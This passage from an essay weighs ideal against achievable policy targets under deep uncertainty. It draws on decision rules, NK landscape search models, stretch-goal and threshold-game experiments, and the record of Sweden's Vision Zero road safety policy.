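The method also needs enough time between the warning and the failure. The book suggests it is particularly useful when people can implement an action quickly compared with the rate of change. A government that waited for a rise in deaths before rebuilding its road network would act too late, unless it had already reserved the land and trained the engineers.

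### Deciding what goes in the table

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) separates structuring a decision from choosing. Structuring means listing the possible actions and futures, and what each action would lead to in each future. Maximin and the other rules apply only after this is done. Much of the work in the applied methods goes into structuring, and Helgeson suggests that it accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens.

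The invented table supports this suggestion. Without the revisable target, minimax regret would have given a tie, because the ideal and achievable targets both have a maximum regret of 50. Adding the third target changed the result more than any argument about the first two could have.

Helgeson describes one way to design such an option, using plans for Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam as an example. Planners begin with a basic policy, such as building another runway, and ask what could make it fail. They then add protections, such as attracting more airlines in case the main one leaves, and decide in advance what would trigger further action. For instance, a rise of more than 10 per cent in aircraft emissions might lead to higher landing fees for dirtier planes. A road ministry could use much the same method to make a fixed target revisable.

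The list of futures also reflects choices. In another of Helgeson's examples, researchers studying Boston's water supply first decided that the reservoirs should have at least a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any year. They then worked backwards to find the climates in which the existing system would fall short. This left only two futures to consider, one wet enough and one too dry, so scientists did not have to give probabilities for every detail of the climate.

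That simplicity means a system with a 90 per cent chance of meeting demand looks the same as one with a 30 per cent chance, because both fall short of the standard. The line dividing the futures also comes from the existing reservoirs, so it may be less useful for judging a new one. Analysts can reduce this bias by dividing the futures again around a different policy, but they still need a standard to divide them by.

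Disagreement about values is harder to handle because it affects the scores themselves. The invented table gives one agreed score for each target in each future. An adviser who cares mostly about deaths and one who cares mostly about travel time will fill in different tables, and the same rule may lead them to different targets. Analysts using robust decision making can test policies against several measures of value, but someone has to choose the measures and decide what to do when no policy does well on all of them.

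Deep uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine whether a government should choose an ideal target or an achievable one. People who accept every score in the table can still reasonably choose zero deaths or 600, depending on how much they fear the worst outcome and what they would accept as good enough. An adviser who says that uncertainty favours one of these targets has also made an assumption about how much to fear the worst outcome or what counts as good enough, and the government should ask what that assumption is.

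## Computer models of searching for better policies

Decision rules such as maximin and minimax regret require a list of options to choose from. A government often has no such list, because it finds out what works by changing one policy, watching the result and then changing another. Researchers who study companies have built computer models of this kind of search, and the philosopher Gerald Gaus has used one of them to argue against using an ideal to guide policy.

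### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model to study how interactions among genes affect evolution. When people apply it to policy, N is the number of features that a government can change, such as whether it uses speed cameras. Each feature has two settings, 0 and 1, so there are 2^N possible combinations, or states. K is the number of other features that affect how much each feature contributes. The value of a state x is the average of these contributions:

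V(x) = (1/N) × Σ_i c_i(the setting of feature i and of the K features that affect it)

The computer draws the contributions at random. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature, and a state is a local peak if all its neighbours are worth less. A government that changes one feature at a time and accepts only improvements will stop at the first local peak it reaches.

If K is 0, each feature has a best setting regardless of the others, so there is only one peak and any series of improvements leads to it. If K is N − 1, changing one feature changes every contribution, so the values of neighbouring states are unrelated. Each state has N neighbours, and the chance that it is better than all of them, which would make it a peak, is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), or about 93 among 1,024 states for ten features.

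The number of peaks also depends on which features affect which. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007), in *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, tested ten patterns of interaction. Adding interactions increased the number of local peaks under every pattern, but changing the pattern while keeping the number of interactions fixed could also increase the number of peaks more than tenfold. In one pattern, the features form groups that do not affect one another, so a searcher could improve each group separately.

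### A three-feature example

Suppose a town is considering wider main roads, frequent buses and a car-free centre. The values below are invented, and each combines safety, convenience and cost.

| State | Wider main roads | Frequent buses | Car-free centre | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (today) | No | No | No | 5 |
| 100 | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| 010 | No | Yes | No | 4 |
| 001 | No | No | Yes | 4 |
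| 110 | Yes | Yes | No | 7 |
| 101 | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| 111 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| 011 (ideal) | No | Yes | Yes | 10 |

The features interact. If the town does nothing else, frequent buses lower the value by 1, perhaps because they get stuck in traffic. They raise it by 1 if the town also widens the main roads, and by 6 if it makes the centre car-free instead.

A town that improves step by step will widen its main roads, which raises the value from 5 to 6, and then add buses, which raises it to 7. It will stop there because any further single change would lower the value. To reach the ideal from today's state, it would have to introduce both the buses and the car-free centre, and introducing either one first would lower the value to 4.

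Suppose the second change may fail and leave the town at 4 for good. If p is the chance of success, heading for the ideal has an expected value of 10p + 4(1 − p). When p is 50 per cent, this equals the 7 that the town could have had by small steps. Two advisers who put the chance at 30 and 70 per cent would therefore give opposite advice.

The break-even point depends heavily on what happens after a failure. A town that introduced its buses but then could not close its centre to cars might still widen its main roads and reach 7, having lost only the years it spent at 4.

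The town could also take the local gains first. From 110, it could close the centre, which lowers the value only to 6, and then narrow the main roads again. If a failed attempt left the value at 6, the town would break even at a 25 per cent chance of success. Taking the local gains first does not rule out the ideal, as long as the town can undo them. But if shops and houses had spread along the wider roads, as in the junction example, narrowing them might be nearly impossible.

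### Gaus's choice between local gains and the ideal

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus treats each possible society as a state and its justice as that state's value. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, explains that this requires two separate measures, one of how just a society is and one of how closely its institutions resemble those of the ideal society. Societies with similar institutions may have very different justice scores.

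Gaus uses these measures to ask when people would need an ideal to find their way:

- On a smooth landscape, like his Mount Fuji, they don't need one.
- On a maximally rugged landscape an ideal is of little use. A society one step from the ideal may be terrible, so people would need almost perfect knowledge of every state along the way.
- On a moderately rugged landscape an ideal could help, because small improvements may lead to a minor peak but nearby states still give some information about one another.

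There is some evidence that real systems are moderately rugged. Rivkin and Siggelkow collected published maps of which decisions affect one another in companies and products. The company maps had 18 to 48 decisions, each affected by about two or three others on average, and the product maps had 13 to 111, each affected by one to seven. A country's institutions may interact more. Gaus relies on fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that institutions consist of many rules that depend strongly on one another and on their surroundings.

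Gaus then argues that people can predict how a society would work only if it resembles their own. The ideal is usually very different, so they know least about it. They face what he calls "The Choice" between making fairly certain local improvements and pursuing a much less certain ideal. He thinks this choice is almost sure to arise as institutions become more numerous and more interdependent.

He gives an example in which a society can leave each of four areas of decision to a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D). The areas are, in order, public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. The society is at BMMM, with a justice score of 50, and some of its members believe that DMDD would score 100. Voting on public goods (DMMM) brings the society closer to this ideal but may lower the score to 40, because incomes are still unequal and the rich may control the vote. Letting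 officials decide incomes instead (BMBM) may raise the score to 60 while taking the society further from the ideal.

If failure left the society at 40, trying for the ideal would break even if it had a one in three chance of success. Gaus would reject this calculation because it assumes the ideal's score of 100 is known. He asks how anyone could be so sure about DMDD when they can hardly say what the next step towards it would be like. He expects people to revise their ideal drastically as they approach it. This objection and Jones's similar one count more against a complete plan for society than against a narrow ideal such as zero road deaths.

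### Replies to Gaus

The journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on the book. Scott Page, who studies complex systems, supports Gaus's approach and supplied the model of markets, bureaucracies and votes. The model has 59,049 possible societies when it covers ten areas of decision instead of four, far too many for anyone to assess one by one.

Fred D'Agostino also accepts the argument. In *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, he describes two layers of complexity. Changing one institution may change others in ways nobody predicted, and the values people use to judge the result also interact. For example, a new law may increase liberty but reduce equality, so a reform that works exactly as intended may still make society worse overall. He compares the link between a reform and its overall value to the Enigma coding machine, in which hidden parts determined which letter lit up when someone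 pressed a key.

Wiens is more critical, although he shares Gaus's doubts about how much people can know. He objects that the model covers how people move towards an ideal but not how they justify calling it the ideal, since each society's justice score is simply given. He also thinks Gaus's own proposal, an "Open Society" where people with different views are free to explore different ways of living, resembles the ideals Gaus rejects more than Gaus notices.

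Gaus answers by comparing the model to game theory. The mathematician John von Neumann and others took words such as "player" and "move" from board games, but later gave them exact definitions that don't depend on board games. "Peak" and "ruggedness" are equally exact in the NK model. This answers people who dismiss the landscape as a mere figure of speech, but it does not meet Wiens's objection, because a score can be defined exactly in a model even if nobody has explained why a society deserves it.

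Wiens and Gaus also differ about what an ideal is for. According to Wiens, Gaus argues that theorists who describe an ideal must always insist on pursuing it, since describing it would otherwise be pointless. Wiens thinks this is hasty, because knowing the ideal could help people see what they give up by settling for a local peak. In his reply to the symposium, Gaus says that theorists need not always choose the ideal over local gains, but must often do so if it is to provide much guidance.

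Gaus also argues that a society needs people with many perspectives to map its possibilities accurately, but that such people will never agree on which society is ideal. His argument bears on deep uncertainty because people who disagree about models or values are looking at different landscapes. The town's council might agree that 110 is better than today's state even if half its members thought 011 was worth 10 and the other half thought it was worth 3.

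### Searching with a map

The NK model lets researchers test search strategies on thousands of random landscapes. Daniel Levinthal brought it to the study of companies in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). His simulated organisations changed a little at a time, and their starting points had a lasting effect on where they ended up. As Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) put it, local adaptation leads to the closest local peak, which may be very far from the best one.

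In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) gave some simulated organisations a crude map. It showed only some of the features and scored each combination of them by its average value over all settings of the others. An organisation used the map to choose a promising region, then improved one feature at a time. The organisations with maps did very well, and they came to dominate when the simulation eliminated weaker ones. Those that changed their map partway through did much worse than those that kept it.

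A crude map that showed only buses and the car-free centre would also help the town. Having both would score 8 on it, the average of 10 without wider roads and 6 with them. The other combinations would score 5.5 or less, so the town would introduce both and then find that it did best without wider roads. But on a map that showed only the main roads, widening them would score 6 and leaving them alone would score 5.75, so the town would widen them and stop at a score of 7.

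The first map works because it includes the ideal's value of 10, which the town could only know by trying the ideal. Searchers in Gavetti and Levinthal's model have two advantages that a real government lacks. Winter, Cattani and Dorsch (2007) note in *The Value of Moderate Obsession* that the maps, however crude, are correct on average, and that nothing prevents a searcher from changing many features at once.

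Csaszar and Levinthal (2016), in *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, allowed some maps to be better than others. Their simulated managers had to divide their time between looking for better policies and looking for a better map. In the near term, they did best by improving policies with the map they had. Over a longer period, they did better by also looking for a better map, and their results varied less. Under some conditions, a more accurate map made performance worse.

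Csaszar and Levinthal point out that no map in the 2000 model was systematically better than another, so searchers had little to gain by changing maps. This would explain the apparent conflict between that model's result and their finding that looking for a better map is worthwhile. Their finding gives some support to revisable long-term goals, provided people can tell when a new goal is better than the old one.

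### Moderate obsession

The searchers in Winter and colleagues' model have only a fixed sense of direction. Each moves across a 64-by-64 grid, where height stands for success and the highest point is typically about 100. The model generates its landscape using fractal geometry rather than the NK model, which gives it shapes like those of real mountains. The searchers start in a flat corner at height zero, where they can't learn anything from their surroundings.

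At each move, a searcher scores the eight neighbouring points:

score = (1 − v) × (scaled gain in height) + v × (1 − θ/90)

Here θ is the angle in degrees between the step and the searcher's preferred direction, and v is the weight on that direction. A searcher with v = 0 would consider only height, and one with v = 1 would ignore it. If staying still scores zero, a searcher with v = 0.5 will accept a fall of about 3 points to take a step in its preferred direction, and one with v = 0.8 will accept about 12.

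Winter and colleagues ran 500 searchers on each of 100 random landscapes. The table gives some of the average final heights, rounded, for searchers whose preferred directions differed only slightly.

| Landscape and average direction | v = 0.2 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugged, towards the centre | 64 | 87 | 21 |
| Smooth, towards the centre | 96 | 94 | 9 |
| Rugged, 22.5 degrees off centre | 62 | 81 | 36 |
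| Rugged, with the ground generally rising that way | 81 | 92 | 82 |

On rugged landscapes, a moderate weight on direction gave the best results, because it carried searchers past the low peaks where more cautious ones stopped. A strong weight was usually disastrous, because searchers often reached high ground and then walked off the other side. Unless the ground rose in their direction, they did worse the longer they continued. On smooth landscapes, the cautious searchers did best.

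*Rugged landscapes* reports a similar result from a simulation of putting health research into practice. With ten features and few interactions between them, cycles of small local trials worked well on their own. As interactions increased, a mixture of these trials and evidence-based interventions worked best.

The model gives some support to having a long-term goal without following it rigidly. But the direction in Winter and colleagues' simulation was broadly right by design, because the highest ground was likely to be near the centre. They did not test searchers who set out in the wrong direction. Even the 22.5-degree error in the table is small compared with the mistakes people might make about transport forty years from now.

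The goal of zero road deaths also differs from a direction on this grid. The model's searchers know which way to change their policies, but an official who wants zero deaths knows only the result she wants. To search as they do, she would need a rule such as "always separate walkers from fast traffic", and this rule could be wrong even if the goal was right. Winter and colleagues give an example closer to the model from the computer industry, where engineers kept trying to make circuits smaller.

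Winter and colleagues warn that individual searches often went against the general pattern, and a country gets only one search. Their averages also measure height at chosen times without adding up a searcher's losses along the way. A government that accepted more road deaths for twenty years to reach a safer network would have to count those deaths.

### Assumed and unchanging landscapes

Researchers choose the landscapes in all these models, so simulations can't be used to find out whether real policy landscapes are rugged enough for a long-term direction to help. A moderate weight on direction worked well in Winter and colleagues' simulation because the high peaks were steep, which stopped searchers from leaving them. They explain that the same weight works poorly if the high ground is a smooth hill, because searchers then drift away from the top. Nobody knows which shape better describes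 transport policy.

Winter and colleagues also discuss an objection from the economist Richard Nelson, who regards the landscape as a product of what people think matters. A town that had never considered closing its centre to cars would see only four of the eight states in the table. After trying it, the town might learn that quiet streets mattered more than it had thought, and change the value it gives to every state.

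The simulated searchers know exactly how high the neighbouring points are, and the landscape does not change while they search. Some models relax the second assumption. In Levinthal's model, organisations whose features depended strongly on one another often failed when their environment changed. Kauffman and Johnsen modelled species that change one another's landscapes. For example, if frogs develop sticky tongues, flies may need slippery feet. Drivers and carmakers also respond to road policy, so a town might spend ten years at 4 to reach an ideal worth 10, then find that people now work from home and the ideal is worth 6. The value of 110 might have fallen too, but a town that had settled there would have benefited from it in the meantime.

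## Experiments on demanding goals and uncertain thresholds

The searchers in these computer models keep to their rule however badly they are doing, but people may give up on a goal that they keep missing, or take wild risks to reach it. Edvardsson Björnberg defended utopian goals but did not settle whether staff lose motivation when a goal is out of reach. Researchers have since tested how people respond to very hard goals. They have also studied games in which a group must together pay enough to prevent a disaster, sometimes without knowing how much is enough.

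### Hard goals and seemingly impossible ones

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people with a hard, specific goal usually do better than people who are only trying to do their best. On this finding, an inspector told to check 40 junctions this month should check more of them than an inspector told to check as many as possible. Epton, Currie and Armitage found 141 papers reporting randomised trials of goal setting, with 16,523 participants. But the benefit of hard goals is best established for well-structured tasks, and it shrinks as tasks become more complicated. Eliminating a country's road deaths is a much less structured task than checking junctions, because nobody knows how to do it.

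In management, a "stretch goal" is one that seems impossible with an organisation's present skills and methods. In his talk *Stretch Goals*, the management professor Sitkin gives the example of Toyota, which developed the Prius after demanding a 100 per cent improvement in fuel efficiency. About half of respondents to a national survey said their employer had used a stretch goal in the past year (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023, *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?*).

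Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011) set out a theory of which organisations stretch goals help in *The paradox of stretch goals*. A stretch goal may lead people to experiment and search widely, or it may frighten them into chaotic changes and quick fixes. The theory predicts the better response in organisations that have recently done well and have spare resources, because they can withstand some failed experiments. The paradox is that struggling organisations with no spare resources are the most tempted to set stretch goals. A transport ministry might likewise announce a target of zero deaths after several bad years, when it has no money to try anything new.

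### Running an airline with a stretch goal

The Prius is weak evidence for stretch goals, because people who collect success stories leave out the companies that set such goals and failed. Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* by assigning goals at random. Their participants ran a simulated start-up airline, deciding each quarter on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the range of services. An airline that grew faster than it could train staff gave poor service and lost customers. Participants played three rounds of ten simulated years each, and the researchers compared total profits in the third round.

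In earlier trials, other people had played the game with instructions simply to make as much profit as they could. The researchers set the stretch goal at a level that only the top tenth of those players had reached, and the moderate goal at a level that half had reached. They ran the experiment twice:

- 134 managers on an executive MBA course played in teams of two or three, with a goal of either $315 million or $60 million. The researchers analysed 39 teams.
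- 59 students played alone, with a goal of roughly $820 million or $143 million. They also had yearly goals along the way, and earned small bonuses for each goal they met.

The students' results were as follows.

| | Stretch goal | Moderate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean profit | $362 million | $149 million |
| Median profit | $185 million | $138 million |
| Standard deviation (spread) of profits | $527 million | $115 million |
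| Willingness to take risks before round three | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Commitment to the goal before round one, out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Commitment to the goal before round three, out of 10 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Among the managers, teams with the stretch goal had a mean profit of $144 million but a median of only $6 million. For teams with the moderate goal, both figures were between $112 million and $120 million. Profits varied much more under the stretch goal in both experiments, but the differences in mean and median were not statistically significant in either. Only 19 per cent of the teams and 13 per cent of the students given the stretch goal reached it or came close. A tenth of the trial players had got that far with no goal, so there is little sign that the stretch goal made success more likely.

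Gary and colleagues conclude that stretch goals do not raise expected performance. The students' results do not quite establish this, because mean profit was more than twice as high under the stretch goal. The researchers compared means on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the few very large profits that produced the gap. With only 59 students, they could easily have missed a real increase in the average. The evidence that stretch goals widen the spread of results is much stronger.

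The students with stretch goals made more large changes, altering a decision by over 30 per cent from one quarter to the next. Many of the new strategies failed. Players close to bankruptcy then stopped experimenting, and most of them remained stuck with low profits. Others lowered their sights. To estimate what the students were really aiming for, Gary and colleagues used a formula in which C is commitment to the assigned goal, on a scale from 0 to 1:

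actual aim = C × assigned goal + (1 − C) × profit in the previous round

For example, a student with a commitment of 0.4, a goal of $820 million and a previous profit of $180 million would now be aiming for $436 million. That is close to the average for the stretch group, whose estimated aims had fallen 47 per cent below their goal, compared with 18 per cent for the moderate group. The stretch group was still aiming almost four times as high as the moderate group, so people who have partly given up on a very demanding goal may still be trying for more than people with an easier one.

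A government might respond differently because it gains something from partial success. The students earned bonuses only for meeting goals, so a near miss earned no more than a large one and they had good reason to gamble. The bonuses cannot fully explain the wider spread of results, though, because results also varied more under the stretch goal among the managers, who played as a class exercise.

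Whether the extra variation is acceptable depends on who bears the losses. Gary and colleagues point out that an investor with shares in many companies can tolerate many failures for the sake of one success like Amazon, but a family with all its money in one business can't. A country with a single road programme is more like the family. Letting twenty regions try different programmes and then copy the best, in line with Jacob Barrett's argument for experiments, would bring it closer to the investor's position, though people in the regions where programmes failed would still bear the losses.

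Some players had reached even the stretch goal in the trials, so these experiments are more informative about very hard goals than about impossible ones. Helping teams find new ideas is one of the main reasons for setting stretch goals, but *Using Stretch Goals to Boost Team Creativity?* (2026) calls the evidence for this effect "surprisingly scarce".

### When a group must pay enough to prevent a disaster

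Each airline succeeded or failed through its own decisions, but many long-term targets depend on several parties. Countries that fish the same sea, for example, will destroy the stock if together they catch too much. Economists study this kind of problem with public-goods games, in which players decide how much of their money to contribute to something that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by free riding, which means keeping the money and benefiting from what the others contribute. The game is a form of the prisoners' dilemma.

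In a threshold game, the players also suffer a large loss unless their contributions reach a certain total. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players do not know that total. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

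Suppose the other nine players contribute 15 chips each. If the tenth contributes nothing, she saves the €6 that 15 chips would cost her but loses €0.75 in earnings and €15 in the disaster, which leaves her €9.75 worse off. She therefore has a selfish reason to pay her share, and in this sense, as the economist Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". If she expects the others to contribute nothing, however, her chips cannot prevent the disaster and she should keep them. The players face a coordination problem, in which each wants to contribute as long as the others do.

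In another version of the game, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every number equally likely. A computerised wheel picked the number after the students had contributed. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips and be certain of avoiding the loss. But if nine players contribute all their chips, for a total of 180, the tenth gains by contributing nothing. She saves €11, loses €1 in earnings and faces a 20 per cent chance of losing €15, which costs her €3 on average, so she is €7 better off. Every player has the same incentive, so the game is again a prisoners' dilemma.

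The researchers also varied whether students knew the exact size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Before contributing, students proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

| What students knew | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
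| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference, but not knowing the threshold halved contributions. When students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one player broke a promise. When they did not know it, about four in five contributed less than they had pledged.

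Only about a third of the students facing an unknown threshold proposed the ideal total of 200. Others thought a lower target would be more credible and so would persuade people to contribute more. In effect, they chose an achievable target over an ideal one, but their groups still contributed less than half of the lower target. The experiment does not show whether a target of 200 would have worked better, because the researchers did not assign targets at random.

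Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough and fail if it was wider, and their experiment strongly supported this. The dividing line can be roughly calculated from the payoffs of the 2012 game. An expensive chip costs €1 and earns its buyer €0.05, so it is worth buying only if it also reduces her expected loss by at least €0.95. With €15 at stake, the chip must cut the chance of disaster by about 6 percentage points. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of R chips, each chip within the range cuts the chance by 1/R. R must therefore be no more than about 16, but the range in that game was 100.

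These students knew that every threshold between 100 and 200 was equally likely, so they did not face deep uncertainty. Cooperation seems to be even harder when groups do not know the probabilities either, although it helps if some members show early that they are willing to pay.

A government cannot solve this problem by announcing an official threshold. The known threshold worked because players would lose €15 if they contributed 149 chips. If ministers agree on a threshold but everyone knows the real one may be elsewhere, each country can still expect to cross the agreed one slightly without being much worse off. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives instead. For example, countries in an agreement could restrict trade with those outside it, as countries did to protect the ozone layer.

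### Pledges that other people review

Countries might keep their promises better if others judged them openly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students in groups of five. Each group had 100 chips, and the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 100. Each student proposed a target, and the median proposal became the group's target. Students then pledged an amount and contributed in two stages. In three versions of the game they also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end, but a bad grade carried no penalty.

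In all versions, with or without grades, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. The 2012 experiment with uncertain thresholds showed the same pattern, although the same researchers ran both experiments at the same university. Grading led groups to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but had much less effect on what they contributed. Contributions rose most when the grading came at the end, to 19 per cent above the level without grades, but this increase could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The average chance of disaster was then 62 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without grades. Pledge and review has looked more effective in some other laboratory games, perhaps because it lets players find out safely whether their partners will cooperate.

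Groups that set the highest possible target, 100 chips, contributed 70 on average, while groups with lower targets contributed 59. The ideal target may not have caused this difference, because the groups chose their own targets, and people who already meant to contribute a lot may have proposed higher ones. Even with 70 chips, a group had a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Early contributions separated good groups from bad ones more clearly than targets did. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had an average target of 94, compared with 85 for the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer. In the first stage, members of the better groups contributed an average of 12.6 chips, while members of the worse groups contributed 5.8. One or two free riders were usually enough to ruin a group, partly because other members cut their contributions after seeing how little the free riders gave.

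When students graded each other at the end, those who had pledged more got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount. A government that announces an ideal target may similarly lose more trust than one that promises less and achieves the same result.

### From a few hours to several decades

Barrett and Dannenberg say that a laboratory experiment cannot predict what countries will do under a climate agreement. It can show what difference a review makes, which is hard to learn from real agreements because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Governments may find cooperation easier than the students in the experiment did, because governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate, while the students were anonymous and played for real money only once. Governments may also find it harder, because a treaty may involve nearly 200 countries instead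 of five or ten players, and countries may state their pledges in ways that are hard to compare.

The exact percentages from these games are therefore a poor guide to policy. The reasoning about incentives should carry over better, because it does not depend on how long the game lasts. A country that pays the full cost of a precaution but gets only a small share of the benefit has a reason to leave the precaution to others, however soon the disaster might come.

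The airline results are harder to apply to long-term policy. The experiment covered thirty simulated years, but the researchers reset the airline to its starting position every ten years, so participants didn't have to deal with failures from an earlier decade. A country that wastes twenty years on the wrong road network cannot return to its starting position. The participants who lost faith in the goal were also the same people who had first pursued it, whereas over forty years, the ministers who miss a target will seldom be the ones who set it. A new minister might drop the target sooner because someone else promised it, or might pursue it with fresh enthusiasm.

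The airline goals were also fixed, whereas people who set a cautious utopia expect to revise it. Gary and colleagues think that lowering an unrealistic goal might restore commitment, but it might also start a pattern of lowering the goal after every failure. They could test this by letting half the teams ask their board for a new goal after the first ten years.

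## The record of zero-death and climate targets

Sweden has aimed for zero road deaths since 1997, and nearly every country has agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C. Critics have called both targets unreachable. Swedish road deaths have since fallen by more than 60 per cent, while global greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising. It is hard to tell how much either target affected the result, because nobody assigned these targets at random, the way Gary and colleagues assigned targets to their airlines.

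### How Sweden came to aim for zero

A group of experts at the Swedish Road Administration, under its safety director Claes Tingvall, came up with Vision Zero in 1995, and parliament adopted it in October 1997. Tingvall (2022), in *Vision zero*, recalls that there was no planned process and no well-developed idea at the start. He thinks the crucial event was that the infrastructure minister accepted the proposal at once.

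The premise of Vision Zero is that it can never be ethically acceptable for people to die or be seriously injured while using the roads. Swedish officials had relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on a life and compares it with the value of benefits such as faster journeys. Tingvall's group rejected that trade-off, along with the usual view of who was to blame for crashes. Investigators used to attribute about 95 per cent of crashes to road users, so governments concentrated on teaching people to behave better. Under Vision Zero, the designers of roads and vehicles must assume that drivers will make mistakes and prevent those mistakes from killing anyone.

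Eveby and Håkansson (2024), in *Vision Zero*, describe the main measures:

- Speed limits depend on what a human body can survive. Limits above 80 kilometres an hour are only for roads with a barrier down the middle, or with very little traffic. Where cars can hit people on foot or on bicycles, the limit should be 30.
- Engineers turn ordinary 13-metre-wide roads into "2+1" roads, which have two lanes in one direction and one in the other, with a barrier between them to prevent head-on crashes. The side with two lanes alternates.
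- Cars remind people to wear seat belts. In the mid-1990s, only 40 per cent of the car occupants who died in Sweden had been wearing one. Officials, researchers, insurers and carmakers wrote a specification for a reminder, which later became part of Europe's car safety ratings. A 2008 study found that 97.5 per cent of people wore belts in cars with reminders and 85.8 per cent in cars without.
- Signs warn drivers about speed cameras, and fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles exceed the limit as they pass one.

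Sweden also replaced many traffic lights with roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes but fewer deaths because the cars are moving slowly. This change came from counting deaths instead of crashes and had little to do with the number zero, since an official with a target of 270 deaths would build the roundabouts too. The speed limits depend more closely on the ideal, because officials worked them out by asking what would prevent every death of a certain kind.

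### Interim targets and Swedish road deaths

The government also set interim targets. The first was to halve yearly road deaths from 540 to 270 by 2007. Rosencrantz (2006) pointed out in *Rational policy goals* that there were still 440 in 2005, and Sweden missed the target by a wide margin. The next target was no more than 220 deaths in 2020. Sweden recorded 204 that year, though the pandemic kept some people off the roads.

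Sweden's present target is to halve road deaths from their 2017–2019 average by 2030, to at most 133, according to *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), a review by Trafikanalys, the government's transport analysis agency. Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, expects the target to be hard to reach. The agency wants 80 per cent of traffic to keep within the speed limit by 2030, but the share in 2024 was 54 per cent.

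| Year | Road deaths in Sweden |
|---|---|
| 1997 | about 540 |
| 2005 | 440 |
| 2019 | 223 |
| 2023 | 229 |
| 2024 | 213 |
| 2025 | 203 |

The 2025 figure is the lowest on record and 62 per cent below the 1997 figure (Trafikanalys, *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, 2026). The statistics have left out suicides since 2010 (Trafikanalys, *Vägtrafikskador 2024*, 2025), which accounts for a small part of the fall.

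Deaths fell by about 2.5 per cent a year up to 2005 and by nearly 5 per cent a year from then until 2019, and have fallen by less than 2 per cent a year since. To get from 203 to 133 by 2030, they would have to fall by 8 per cent a year. The goal was zero throughout, so it does not by itself explain why progress sped up and then slowed. The time it took to rebuild roads and replace old cars may explain more.

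### Sweden beside other countries

The rates in this table are rough, and all the death counts outside Sweden are provisional.

| | Road deaths in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 203 | −5% | 19 |
| Norway | 111 | +28% | 20 |
| Great Britain | 1,556 | −3% | 23 |
| European Union | 19,400 | −3% | 43 |
| United States | 36,640 | −7% | 107 |

Great Britain is probably the most useful comparison. Its governments set ordinary percentage targets for part of this period and never organised national policy around zero. *Numbers killed or seriously injured in crashes in Britain on the rise*, from the road safety charity Brake, reports the 2025 figure and a 4 per cent rise in serious injuries. British road deaths have fallen by about 57 per cent from about 3,600 in 1997, close to Sweden's 62 per cent. American deaths fell by only about 13 per cent,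 from roughly 42,000 to the estimate in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). Vision Zero therefore seems to have made little difference when Sweden is compared with Britain, but an enormous one when it is compared with the United States.

Neither comparison isolates the target's effect. Americans drive much more than Swedes. British drivers bought many of the same cars as Swedish drivers, including cars with the seat belt reminders that Sweden had helped to develop. If Vision Zero saved lives in Britain through these cars, comparing the two countries makes it look less effective than it was.

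Norway adopted a similar vision, yet its road deaths rose from 87 to 111 in one year, according to MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026). With about 100 deaths a year, chance alone can easily move the total by ten, so one bad year is weak evidence about Norwegian policy.

Many governments now combine an ideal target with a nearer, more achievable one, but the nearer one can be missed too. The European Union aims to halve road deaths by 2030 and reach zero by 2050 (POLIS, *EU road deaths decline in 2025, but progress remains slow*, 2026). Most member states are not on track for the 2030 target, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. Finland's target would mean about 100 road deaths in 2030, but the country had 177 by late December 2025, with little improvement in three years (MTV Uutiset, 2025).

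### Studies of whether targets reduce deaths

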